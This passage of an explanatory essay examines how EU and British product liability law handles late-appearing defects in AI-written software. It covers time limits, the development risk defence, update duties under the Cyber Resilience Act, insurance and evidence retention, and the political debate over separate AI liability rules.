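A *substantial modification* starts a new ten-year period. Safety rules for a type of product may define the term. If they don't, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and must also increase the risk or change the hazard. A software update can be a substantial modification, though a routine security update wouldn't be. So can a change that an AI system makes by continuing to learn after its sale. If the pump maker added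 automatic dosing in June 2033 and this met the test, the new period would last until June 2043 and cover the overdose in 2038.

This rule fits badly with software that coding agents rewrite every week. The original code may all be gone after ten years, but the period will still have expired if no single update was substantial. If a routine update introduced a dangerous defect in January 2037, a patient injured immediately would have at most two months to sue.

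### Could anybody have discovered the flaw?

Under the *development risk defence*, a company can defeat a claim by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, because the directive's standard is the "most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible".

Suppose no person could have read the pump's code, but another AI system might have found the rounding error. No court has applied the defence to such a case, so any answer is an inference from the text. The wording doesn't require the discoverer to be human, so if an AI model on general sale in 2027 could have found the error, the maker should lose, even if it had never heard of the model. The text doesn't mention cost either, so the defence would probably fail even if finding the error took a search as expensive as the one that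 exposed the OpenBSD flaw.

A model that few people can use is a harder case. A company that wasn't among the first partners given Claude Mythos Preview could reasonably argue that what the model might have found was not accessible. In 1997, when the EU's Court of Justice considered the same defence in the 1985 law, it also held that the knowledge must have been accessible.

The parties will also argue about which date counts. The directive considers the state of knowledge when the product goes on sale "or" while it is within the manufacturer's control, and a maker keeps control for as long as it can send software updates. Suppose a product goes on sale in 2027, when no model could find the error, but ordinary models can find it by 2031, when the maker still controls the product. The maker would say that the "or" lets it rely on 2027. The patient would say that the defect must have stayed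 undiscoverable for the whole period of control. The directive's introduction doesn't settle the question, because one passage mentions only the period of control and another repeats the "or".

An English case on the old law suggests another way to attack the defence. In 2001 a judge rejected it for blood infected with hepatitis C because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection, even though no test could identify the infected bags. A patient could similarly argue that everybody in 2027 knew that AI-written code contains mistakes. Accepting this argument would remove the defence for almost all software, so a court might require knowledge of the particular kind of mistake.

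The maker also has to prove its case years later. If a 2042 model finds the error in seconds, that doesn't show whether it could have been found in 2027, so experts would have to run a 2027 model without hinting where to look. Even if that model missed the error in 100 runs, its chance of finding it could still be as high as 3% per run, by the rule of three. At that rate, another 100 runs would have a 95% chance of finding the error. A maker that ran the best reviewers before release and kept the results would have a stronger case, though not a certain one.

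The outcome may also depend on the country. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely under the 1985 law. Governments can keep such rules if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026, and they can introduce new ones for specific types of product.

### Updates and reports after sale

The directive doesn't require anyone to update a product. But if a product becomes unsafe because it lacks a necessary update that the maker could have supplied, the maker can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale. The maker is still fully liable if a hacker exploited the flaw, though a court may reduce the compensation if the victim carelessly failed to install an update.

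The duty to update comes from a separate law, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to fix vulnerabilities without delay for at least five years after sale, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their products. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a remedy.

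This should shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, but it does less for undiscovered flaws, which produce no reports. A flaw that a company finds before anyone exploits it also produces no report. The Act also leaves out medical devices such as the pump, which have their own rules on reporting serious incidents.

The two laws cover different lengths of time. A company that sells a smart lock in 2028 may be able to stop issuing updates in 2033, but people can bring claims until 2038. If an AI reviewer finds a dangerous flaw in 2035, the company would probably still have control of the lock as the directive defines it, because it could still send an update. It might then send one to avoid claims.

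### How much liability can do as oversight

Delay weakens that threat. Suppose a defect will cause €10 million of harm in 13 years. If a company discounts future costs by 8% a year, preventing that harm is worth about €3.7 million today. But if 5% of such companies close each year, there is only a 51% chance that this one will still exist when the claims arrive. If half the victims never connect their injuries with the product, the expected cost to the company falls to:

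€10 million ÷ 1.08^13 × 0.95^13 × 0.5 ≈ €0.94 million

A check that costs €1.5 million and would prevent the harm is worth doing for the victims' sake, but it would lose the company money. The figure is invented, but the longer harm takes to appear, the more likely a company is to close before victims can sue. The directive allows but doesn't require governments to compensate the victims of companies that no longer exist.

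Insurance could cover that gap, and insurers could require better checks before covering a product. The directive doesn't require companies to buy insurance, although medical-device rules require makers to have enough money or insurance for likely claims. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, so a pump maker that closed in 2035 might have no cover in 2040. Insurers also set prices from past claims, which don't yet exist for slow defects in AI-written products. An insurer that covers 400 products from one coding agent could face no claims or 400, so it has good reason to learn which AI system wrote the software.

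Evidence also disappears over time. Medical-device rules require makers to keep technical documents for ten years after selling the last device of a type, or 15 years for implants. If the maker sold its last pump in 2030, it could destroy the documents in 2045, seven years before the patient's right to claim expires. A company has to disclose only the evidence it has, so it may benefit from deleting an agent's logs early, but it may later need those logs to prove the development risk defence. Legally requiring companies to keep the model's version, its instructions and the test results for 25 years would remove this conflict, and storing them would cost little.

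Liability works best as oversight when a defect injures people visibly and soon, and the company is still in business. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects after approval, whereas judges hear about a defect only when somebody sues. Member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts. These judgments could warn other companies that use the same coding agent, but a company facing a claim can settle it privately before a court rules.

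### The dispute over separate AI rules

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue under national laws that require proof of fault. It withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. That December, a committee of the European Parliament decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

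Members of the European Parliament returned to the argument in a debate on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new AI liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full set of rules. According to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the withdrawn proposal but national governments had been reluctant.

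The phone charger comparison partly describes existing law, since the new directive makes a software company liable for a fire in the same way. Soares reports a stronger argument from Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*, a study for the Parliament found both the new directive and the withdrawn proposal inadequate for high-risk AI and called for a dedicated law that doesn't require proof of fault. Reviving the withdrawn proposal would do little about late harm, because it left time limits to national law.

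### The British proposals

Great Britain still has a ten-year limit on claims, with no extension for injuries that appear late. Lawyers argue in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) that the limit often ends claims before people could know what injured them. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 that runs until 14 January 2027.

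The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals close to the EU rules. Software and AI systems would count as products. The time limit would rise to 25 years for latent harm and would restart if the producer substantially modified the product. Courts could presume a defect in cases with exceptional problems of evidence. The existing defences would remain but be adapted for digital products. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) also raised the problem of software that changes repeatedly after sale, which the EU directive handles poorly.

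The final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass a law. Unless that law applied to products already sold, a patient in England with the 2027 pump would have no claim under these rules when symptoms appeared in 2040. A patient in Northern Ireland could have one, because Northern Ireland is to adopt the EU directive, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*.

The British government is also considering some of the losses that the EU directive leaves out. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that the government promised in its October 2026 budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Even if a defective product had let the attackers in, the company could not have claimed its losses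 under the EU directive.
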